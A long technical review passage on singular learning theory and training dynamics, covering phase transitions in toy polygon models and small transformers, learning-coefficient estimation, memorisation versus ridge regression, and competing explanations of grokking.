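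The loss stayed on plateaus at the losses of the known critical points, with the arrows in the corresponding shapes, and dropped suddenly between them. The longest sequence of transitions that the paper lists goes from a 4-gon with one dead corner to a 4-gon with no dead corners and one positive bias (the 4⁺-gon), then to the 5-gon, and finally to the 5⁺-gon. The other sequences remain among the 4-gons, with dead corners coming back into use. At each transition the loss fell and the estimated learning coefficient rose.

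These starting points make the pattern easier to see. According to the paper, the 4-gon start was chosen to encourage runs to pass through high-loss critical points. The appendix shows seven more runs, described as all those from 30 random seeds that had a transition, so most seeds produced none. The second set of runs started from samples of a posterior that, at n = 100, already favours simple, high-loss phases. The experiments therefore show that SGD can pass through these phases in this order, but not how often it would from an ordinary random start.

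No training run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although posterior sampling had confirmed that transition. At n = 1,000, the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the posterior mass of the 5-gon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition might occur in training with a low probability per step. The two solutions compute different functions, so a run that stays at the 5-gon departs from the posterior in the function it has learned as well as in its weights.

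### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training makes a dynamical transition from one phase to another, the posterior has a transition between the same two phases at some sample size. They call this posterior transition the Bayesian antecedent of the dynamical one. Their definition of a posterior transition is looser than usual, because it requires only that two phases swap places in the ranking by posterior mass, and neither has to be the most probable phase.

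Under the hypothesis, transitions in SGD training have corresponding transitions in the posterior, but not necessarily the reverse. A barrier may keep SGD from following a posterior transition, so the absence of a transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon in training is compatible with the hypothesis.

Half of the hypothesis follows almost automatically, because a dynamical transition lowers the loss, and with enough examples the phase with the lower loss always has the lower free energy. The other half requires the old phase to have been more probable at some smaller n. If the constants are equal, the new phase must then have a higher learning coefficient. A transition in training that lowered both the loss and the learning coefficient would therefore refute the hypothesis, unless the constants differed enough to make the old phase more probable at small n.

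The free-energy curves cross for most of the observed transitions. The curves for the 4⁺-gon and the 5-gon, for example, cross at about n = 380. The results are inconclusive for two transitions between 4-gons with several dead corners. Their curves would cross at very small n, where the formula is least reliable and a small error in a learning coefficient can change the result. These coefficients are also estimates, because the loss has no well-defined second derivative at a 4-gon and the paper gives no exact values for the 4-gons with six features.

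The transition from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon is more revealing because SGD moved from the more probable of the two phases to the less probable one. The free energies in the table are equal at about n = 1,590, but the runs used only 1,000 examples. At that size, the formula gives the 5-gon about 31 times the posterior mass of the 5⁺-gon. The neglected constants could change this ratio, but Chen and colleagues' posterior samples at n = 1,000 also contain more 5-gons than 5⁺-gons.

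This follows from the shape of the loss. Suppose the sixth arrow is zero and the sixth bias is negative. Raising the bias leaves the loss unchanged until the bias reaches zero, and then lowers the loss until the bias reaches 1/12. There is no barrier along this path, and once the bias is positive, the gradient pushes it towards 1/12. The posterior at n = 1,000 favours the 5-gon because the three free directions affect it more than the improvement in fit does, but the number of free directions does not affect a gradient step.

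This case is consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only a crossing at some sample size. But the antecedent here is a crossing at 1,590 examples, which cannot have caused a change in a network trained on 1,000.

### Stages in two small transformers

For larger networks, researchers usually don't know the critical points or the exact learning coefficients, but they can still check whether the estimated coefficient changes when the network's behaviour does. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. It contains components called attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence.

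The first network has about three million weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The second has about 50,000 weights and performs in-context linear regression. Each input sequence contains pairs of x and y generated by one linear rule, and the network must predict y for the next x. The rule is different in every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the preceding pairs.

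Hoogland and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the smoothed curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Network | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use position |
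| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads find earlier copies of the current token and predict what followed them |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict zero, the best guess without context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the sequence |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical sequences but gets worse on unusually large inputs |

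Each network also had a fifth stage, in which the researchers found no significant change. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. The researchers set the stage boundaries using only the estimated coefficient, so the match with the behavioural measurements is good evidence that the estimate responds to real changes in the network.

The estimate rose at every transition in the polygon model, but in the transformers it fell during the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth stages. During those two regression stages, many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero, so the network's output no longer depended on many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

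A stage in which both the loss and the learning coefficient fall could in principle refute the antecedent hypothesis. If the constants don't matter, the posterior would never have preferred the earlier solution, so only training dynamics could explain why the network spent so long there. But these stages don't cleanly refute the hypothesis, because the changes are gradual, nobody has identified the critical points at either end, and the estimated learning coefficient may not equal the true one.

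### What the estimate measures during training

The learning coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator anyway. At a checkpoint with weights w*, they run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics on a tempered posterior with an added penalty, γ|w − w*|²/2, that keeps the sampler close to w*. The estimate is

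λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

A simple case shows what this measures. Suppose that the loss near w* is quadratic with curvature h in one direction. The sampled weights have variance 1/(nβh + γ) in that direction, which therefore contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. The exact learning coefficient would count the direction as 1/2 for any positive h. With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues give for their two-layer language model, nβ is about 21.7 and γ is 100. A direction with curvature 100 then contributes 0.48, but one with curvature 1 contributes only 0.09. The estimate can therefore rise because existing directions have become steeper, even if the exact coefficient is the same. This is probably not the whole explanation of the stages, because in the regression model several standard measures of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries.

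If the loss instead has gradient g and no curvature in some direction, the sampler drifts downhill and that direction contributes a negative amount, −(nβ)²g²/γ. With the same settings, a gradient of 0.5 subtracts about 1.2. A larger γ shrinks this negative term, but the estimate then leaves out more of the shallow directions.

Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when γ is large enough, and wonder whether a "stably evolving equilibrium" could explain this. That would be close to the weaker, quasi-static claim that SGD is in equilibrium within a phase. But the γ penalty holds the sampler near the checkpoint w* wherever w* is, so the sampler can settle there and give a stable estimate even if SGD has not settled.

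In the polygon model, Chen and colleagues could check their estimates of the learning coefficient against exact values. They estimated 7.7 for the 5-gon (exact value 7), 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon (8.5) and 9.0 for the 6-gon (8.5). For these estimates, they adjusted the sampler's step size for each group of polygons and discarded chains that escaped to a lower loss. They could not adjust the step size this way during training, because they did not know in advance which polygon a run would visit. With one fixed setting, some estimates for highly degenerate 4-gons were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient, but the estimates were still in the right order.

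Recent papers raise the same concerns. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler isn't guaranteed to converge, that its convergence is hard to measure without known values, and that calibrating its settings can take a lot of computation. Its algorithm gives exact local coefficients, but only for polynomials in two variables. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler had to be tuned for numerical stability, and its step sizes differ by a factor of 300 between experiments. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact coefficients for another model and suggests testing the estimator on them in future work.

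*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward). It too notes that the estimate approximates the true coefficient only near a local minimum.

### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use the free energy to make a more specific prediction. Their network also infers a linear rule from examples, but each training sequence uses one of only M fixed rules, or "tasks". The network can either memorise the M tasks and work out which one fits the sequence, or use ridge regression, which estimates the rule from the examples alone and shrinks the estimate towards zero. Ridge regression also works for tasks outside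 the training set.

For example, suppose there is one input and the two training tasks are to multiply it by 1 or by −1. With the paper's noise variance of 0.125, the network receives the input 1 with answer 0.9. The memorising strategy estimates a multiplier of almost exactly 1, which is better than ridge regression's estimate of 0.9/1.125 = 0.8. But if the true multiplier is 0.4, which was not a training task, and the network receives the answer 0.4 for the same input, memorising still gives about 1, whereas ridge regression gives 0.36.

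Memorising has the lower training loss for every finite M, although its advantage shrinks as M grows. It should also need a more complex network when there are more tasks to store. From the trade-off between loss and learning coefficient, Carroll and colleagues derive three expectations:

- With few tasks, memorising has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, so training should go straight to it.
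- With an intermediate number, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so the network should approach it first and leave it later.
- With many tasks, the advantage of memorising is so small that the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, using values of M from 1 to 32,768, and trained one more network on unlimited tasks. All the networks started from the same weights, so the differences between them came from the data. The researchers tracked each network's error on new tasks and how close its predictions were to those of each of the two strategies.

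The results followed the expected pattern. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised. The error was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. With 362 tasks or more, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks finished between the two strategies, and their loss was still falling slowly.

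The estimated learning coefficients of the fully trained networks also supported the explanation. For networks that memorised, the estimate rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed the ridge solution's value at around the M where the temporary ridge stage first appeared. The estimate unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues take as a sign that the networks may have memorised incompletely.

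This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the theory predicts how the path should change with M. But the main comparison uses the final network trained on unlimited tasks as a stand-in for the temporary ridge stage, rather than measuring that stage directly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions that govern training need not be the ones where training ends.

The theory also predicts that, for any finite M, a network should eventually leave ridge regression. The networks with 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues list four possible reasons: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference. They reach no firm conclusion.

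They do not claim that training steps correspond to a particular n, and a simple conversion would be hard to defend. If the loss gap between the strategies were 0.1 and the difference in learning coefficients were 100, the free energies would cross at about 9,100 sequences. But the network with 128 tasks was closest to ridge regression on new tasks after about 15 million sequences. For the free energies to cross there with the same loss gap, the difference in coefficients would have to be about 91,000.

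Other explanations of such temporary solutions do not involve the posterior. In Nguyen and Reddy's model of a related classification task, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, a network learns to use the context faster than it learns to memorise, so the general solution appears first. Targeted regularisation can later cause memorisation to replace it.

### Testing for a cause

All three studies find that training visits simpler solutions before more complex ones, at least for part of the run. The studies are not independent, since Murfet is an author of each. Despite its title, Hoogland and colleagues' paper does not establish a causal connection between degeneracy and development, and leaves that to future work. The deep linear network with two targets showed that training and the posterior can go through the same sequence of solutions even when training is far from equilibrium.

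Studies of the loss surface show how this could happen in transformers. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) considers a network that must predict each token from several preceding ones. It shows that solutions using fewer preceding tokens are nearly stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero, so training slows down there. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces another sequence task to a loss surface with two attention parameters. The surface has a flat region near the start, a sharp cliff and a second flat region, which match the plateau, sudden drop and final plateau of the training curve.

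The second model does make a quasi-static assumption. It supposes that the other weights adjust so quickly that they always minimise the loss for the current attention parameters. But they minimise the loss alone, with no contribution from the volume of weights, so the sudden drop does not depend on a crossing of free energies.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to move the posterior transition while leaving the average gradient almost unchanged. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the number of tasks affects both. Changing the number of training examples in the polygon model would come closer to isolating the posterior transition. The formula puts the crossing from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon at about 380 examples, so one could start SGD at the 4⁺-gon with either 200 or 1,000 examples and train for the same number of steps. Since the formula is unreliable at 200,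 posterior sampling would have to confirm which phase is more probable there. If runs with 200 examples stayed at the 4⁺-gon and runs with 1,000 left it, that would support an equilibrium cause. If both sets of runs left at similar times, the shape of the loss would be enough to explain the transition.

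## Grokking as a test of the equilibrium account

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but gives correct answers on new data only much later. A fixed training set gives a fixed posterior, so an equilibrium account has to explain how the network's behaviour can change so much while the equilibrium stays the same.

### Modular addition

Researchers usually study grokking with modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 53, for example, the answer to 30 + 40 is 17. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn the arithmetic from examples. It trains on some of the p² pairs, and researchers use the rest to test whether it has learned the rule.

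575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* is a public record of two training runs. In one, a small transformer trained on half of the 2,809 pairs for p = 53 passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 93 but did not pass 90% test accuracy until epoch 1,637.

A memorising solution stores the training answers one by one, like a lookup table, and is no help with other pairs. A generalising solution places the numbers around a circle. It represents a by the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number, adds the angles for a and b, and gives each possible answer c the score

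cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The correct answer scores 1. With p = 53 and k = 1, the answers on either side of it score 0.993, so a network can better distinguish the correct answer by adding the scores for several values of k. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) reports between four and seven such circuits in the networks trained with its largest prime.

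### Training time and number of examples

The usual plot of grokking shows test accuracy against training time for one data set. Another plot shows equilibrium test accuracy against the number of examples n. Both curves can rise sharply, but neither rise explains the other.

Suppose that for p = 53 the equilibrium changed from memorising to generalising at 800 examples. With 1,404 examples, the posterior would favour generalising equally at epochs 100 and 1,637. With 500 examples, a run that had reached equilibrium would not generalise however long it continued. The equilibrium curve can therefore predict whether a network eventually generalises, but not how long it takes.

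Many experiments instead measure the state of the network after a fixed amount of training. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained transformers on modular addition for up to 40,000 steps, with 50 random seeds for each prime p and training fraction. They measured how much the network's internal activity concentrates in its five strongest directions, a sign of an organised solution. The concentration rose when the training set contained about 39–42% of all pairs, and the rise became steeper as p grew. The variation between seeds also kept growing with p, which Bi and colleagues take as strong evidence against a gradual change.

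They could not determine whether the transition is first-order. One statistic suggested that it is for the two largest primes, but the runs did not split into the two groups expected if two phases coexisted. The runs also may not have reached equilibrium. With batches of 512 and 40% of the pairs used for training, 40,000 steps make about 2,300 passes through the training data for p = 149 but only 325 for p = 397.

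### A first-order transition in each neuron

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treat grokking as an equilibrium phenomenon that depends on the number of examples, the noise and the width. In their main model, the inputs x are Gaussian and the target is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with z = w*·x

where w* is a fixed unit vector. The network has one hidden layer, and learning the cubic part requires neurons whose weights w align with w*. Langevin training with weight decay continues until the distribution of weights stops changing, so it samples the posterior.

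In their mean-field theory, which treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution, minus the log probability of a neuron's overlap Φ = w·w* is d times a function of Φ, where d is the number of inputs. One term of this function is the prior's penalty on large overlaps. The other is a reward for reducing the network's errors, and its strength is proportional to

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

Here N is the number of neurons, σ² is the noise strength and σ_a² sets the scale of the output weights. When u is small, the only minimum is at Φ = 0. At u ≈ 30.2, for ε = −0.3, two other minima become as deep as the one at Φ = 0, one with a large positive overlap and one with a large negative overlap. This is a first-order transition for a single neuron.

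Only some of the neurons align at first. They reduce the network's errors, so aligning the others would reduce the errors by less. The network is then in a mixed phase, like vapour that has partly condensed into droplets in a closed container. With more data or less noise, the remaining neurons also align.

Rubin and colleagues tested the theory on 200 trained networks at each of several sizes. At the base size, with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, the formula predicts the transition at a noise level of σ² ≈ 0.18. The networks began to learn the cubic part at around that level, and the change was sharper in larger networks. The measured distribution of overlaps agreed well with the theory. An infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

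These results are good evidence for a phase transition in the posterior, but they do not explain the delay. To simplify the calculation, the theory replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test loss. For modular addition, the paper solves the equations numerically without training networks, and the calculation uses all p² pairs as training data, so none are left for testing.

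An appendix does show a delay. With 600 examples and 700 neurons, test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then fell sharply. The theory does not predict when this happens.

The barrier between a neuron's minima could cause a delay. Solving the equations for the base settings gives a barrier of about 0.01d at the transition, where d is the number of inputs. For 150 inputs the barrier is 1.5, which slows the crossing by a factor of only about 4.5. For 1,500 inputs it would be 15, which would slow the crossing by a factor of about three million. The barrier could therefore explain a long wait in much larger networks of this kind, but not in the base-size networks that matched the theory.

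### Learning coefficients of the two solutions

Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the learning coefficient λ for both kinds of solution by sampling around trained networks. For networks that generalise, the estimate grew linearly with p and was within a factor of two of the theoretical value. It was also within about 10% for networks that had learned different numbers of circuits.

To obtain networks that could only memorise, they replaced addition with a random table of answers. The estimate then grew roughly as p². For tables of up to 25 symbols, it almost equalled the number of answers memorised, apart from a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger tables, which the networks had trouble memorising.

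Between solutions that fit equally well, the posterior tends to favour the one with the lower coefficient. The estimates therefore suggest that it favours generalising once there are enough examples to give memorising a higher coefficient than generalising. However, a network that has memorised a random table may differ from one that is partway through learning addition.

During training on addition, the estimates followed the test loss, although they used only training data. A commenter on the post doubted that the estimates reveal the transition, because the fall in training loss could also explain their rise.

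Watanabe's expansion does not cover this comparison. It assumes that the training loss stays close to the expected loss on new data, but a memorising network has low training loss and high test loss. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob says that in the cases of interest, such estimates do not approach the limit the theory predicts, even approximately.

### Late feature learning

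In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that the delay occurs because the network first fits the training data while behaving like a linear model with fixed features ("lazy" training). Only later does it change the features ("rich" training) and find a solution that generalises. In their account, the delay requires a lazy start, initial features that suit the task poorly, and a data set large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

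*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large starting weights and small weight decay. Training is first biased towards solutions that overfit, and a different bias later corrects this. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the late stage for gradient flow on general losses. Training first reaches a surface of critical points, almost as if there were no weight decay. After a time of order 1/γ, where γ is the strength of weight decay, it drifts along that surface towards smaller weights.

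The diagonal linear network shows how this produces a delay. Suppose the training example is again input (1, 2) with target 2, and the correct rule is to copy the second input, so the correct effective weights are (0, 1). Weight decay shrinks the product u_i v_i from α², where α is the starting scale, to α² exp(−2γt) by time t. The network therefore fits the example almost immediately, then passes through the solutions that gradient flow would have reached from smaller and smaller starting scales, α exp(−γt).

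The table shows this for α = 10 and γ = 0.001. The test error is the mean squared error for independent inputs of variance 1.

| Time | Effective starting scale | Effective weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.200 |
| 2,300 | 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.194 |
| 4,600 | 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.012 |
| 6,900 | 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.0001 |

The training error is close to zero at all four times. The test error hardly changes for 2,300 time units and then falls by more than 90% over the next 2,300, although the run crosses no barrier and has no gradient noise. Halving the weight decay doubles this delay. Starting at α = 0.1 removes it, because the network is already near the correct weights when it first fits the example.

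### What shortens the delay

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, tested how several changes affected the grokking delay in a one-layer transformer with p = 67. The delay largely disappeared at all three network widths they tried when they replaced weight decay with a rule that rescaled the weights to a total length of 30 after every step. Training on more of the pairs also reduced the delay. Learning x² + y instead of x + y lengthened it.

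The first result fits an explanation based on the size of the weights, but small weights are not necessary to largely eliminate grokking. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser called WanD, which adds noise and steers away from training-loss values it has already visited often. It largely eliminated grokking without weight decay, even though the length of the weight vector grew to about 175. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

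On modular addition, WanD and the standard optimiser AdamW both generalised after about 2,000 steps. WanD therefore removed the gap between fitting and generalising mainly by fitting the training data later. On x² + y, however, a combination of WanD and AdamW generalised nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone.

### Is the memorising network a glass?

Zhang and colleagues compare memorising to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass. The training loss falls before the weights can reach their most probable arrangement, and the weights then relax slowly towards it.

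To find the equilibrium, they estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They used Wang–Landau sampling because ordinary sampling would spend nearly all its time in the largest regions. Wang–Landau sampling keeps a running estimate of the volumes and pushes the weights away from combinations it has already visited. The sampler ran for 60 million updates on modular addition, which took about 6,000 GPU-hours.

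At low training loss, most of the volume belonged to networks that generalise. AdamW first reached a low training loss with poor test accuracy, far from equilibrium, and test accuracy improved later. When the length of the weight vector was fixed, training stayed close to the equilibrium curve. On a third task, x³ + xy² + y, neither the trained networks nor those at equilibrium generalised.

Zhang and colleagues found no region of low volume between memorising and generalising networks. They also found that equilibrium test accuracy changed continuously with training loss. They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and that their results overturn Rubin and colleagues' claim.

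This conclusion is too strong. Rubin and colleagues' barrier is in the distribution of a single neuron's weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for one in the test accuracy of the whole network. Suppose that each of 100 neurons has to cross a barrier independently, and that test accuracy rises with the number that have crossed. If the states on either side of each neuron's barrier have equal volume, the total volume is largest when 50 neurons have crossed and falls smoothly as the number approaches 0 or 100. A plot of volume against test accuracy would show no barrier, even though each neuron has to cross one.

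Rubin and colleagues' theory also predicts a gradual change in the output during the mixed phase. In their modular-addition calculation, the error falls continuously to about 70% of its initial size as the noise decreases through that phase. Zhang and colleagues' result still counts against an abrupt jump of the whole network between two equilibria. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may arise because their task and architecture differ from Rubin and colleagues'.

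The evidence that the network behaves like a glass is weaker than the evidence that it is out of equilibrium. The diagonal network in the table is also far from equilibrium during its plateau, but it drifts at a rate set by weight decay. In a glass, relaxation usually slows as the material ages. Zhang and colleagues leave detailed comparisons with real glasses to future work.

### Can gradient noise end the wait?

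Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network stays in a metastable phase until gradient noise carries it over a barrier. They trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights, in which weight decay creates separate minima where the network has learned zero, one or two features. Started in the one-feature minimum, the network stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then left abruptly. The logarithm of the escape time grew almost linearly with m/η, the batch size divided by the step size, as the law for noise-driven escape over a barrier predicts.

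The slope of this line was 0.15, although the lowest barrier is only about 0.003 high. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many dimensions of weight space, but the difference might instead come from the scale of the temperature. If the temperature is ηc/(2m), where c is the noise variance, a barrier of height b gives a slope of 2b/c. With a variance of 0.04, a barrier of 0.003 would then give a slope of 0.15.

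These experiments show that a trapped network can take a long time to escape, but not that ordinary training gets trapped. From a random start, the same network reached the best minimum in about 10 epochs. A linear network also cannot memorise these data. In a version with only 25 training examples, test error did fall late, but before that the training error had levelled off well above zero.

Zhang and colleagues' AdamW runs are stronger evidence against noise as a general explanation. They used the full training set at every step, so they had no gradient noise, and the networks still grokked. Random batches were therefore not necessary, although something else could have pushed those networks over a barrier, since *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that sudden generalisation can coincide with instability in the optimiser.

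### Equilibrium for the destination, dynamics for the delay

The equilibrium and dynamical accounts are compatible if the posterior determines which solution training reaches and the dynamics determine how long it takes. In the diagonal network, the most probable weights give the correct rule whatever the starting scale, while the starting scale and weight decay determine the delay. For modular addition, the sampled volumes and the learning coefficients suggest that the posterior favours solutions that generalise when there are enough examples.

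An experimenter could test this combination by varying only the starting scale, which should change the delay but not the final function. Weight decay is less useful for this test because it also acts as a prior, so changing it can change the final function as well as the delay.

The transition that Bi and colleagues measured seems hard to reconcile with the combination. If memorising raises λ by about one unit per example, and generalising raises it by an amount proportional to p, the two increases are equal when n is proportional to p. The fraction of the p² pairs needed for generalising would then shrink as 1/p, by a factor of about 2.7 between p = 149 and p = 397. Bi and colleagues found no significant shift in the fraction.

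Bi and colleagues' runs may have stopped too early to show the equilibrium. 575-lab's second run trained for 40,000 epochs on only 30% of the pairs for p = 113, and it generalised. With the same amount of data, Bi and colleagues' 40,000 steps would be about 5,300 epochs. The two experiments used different networks, so this is only weak evidence that the boundary near 40% would move with longer training. The estimates for random tables also may not apply to memorising addition.
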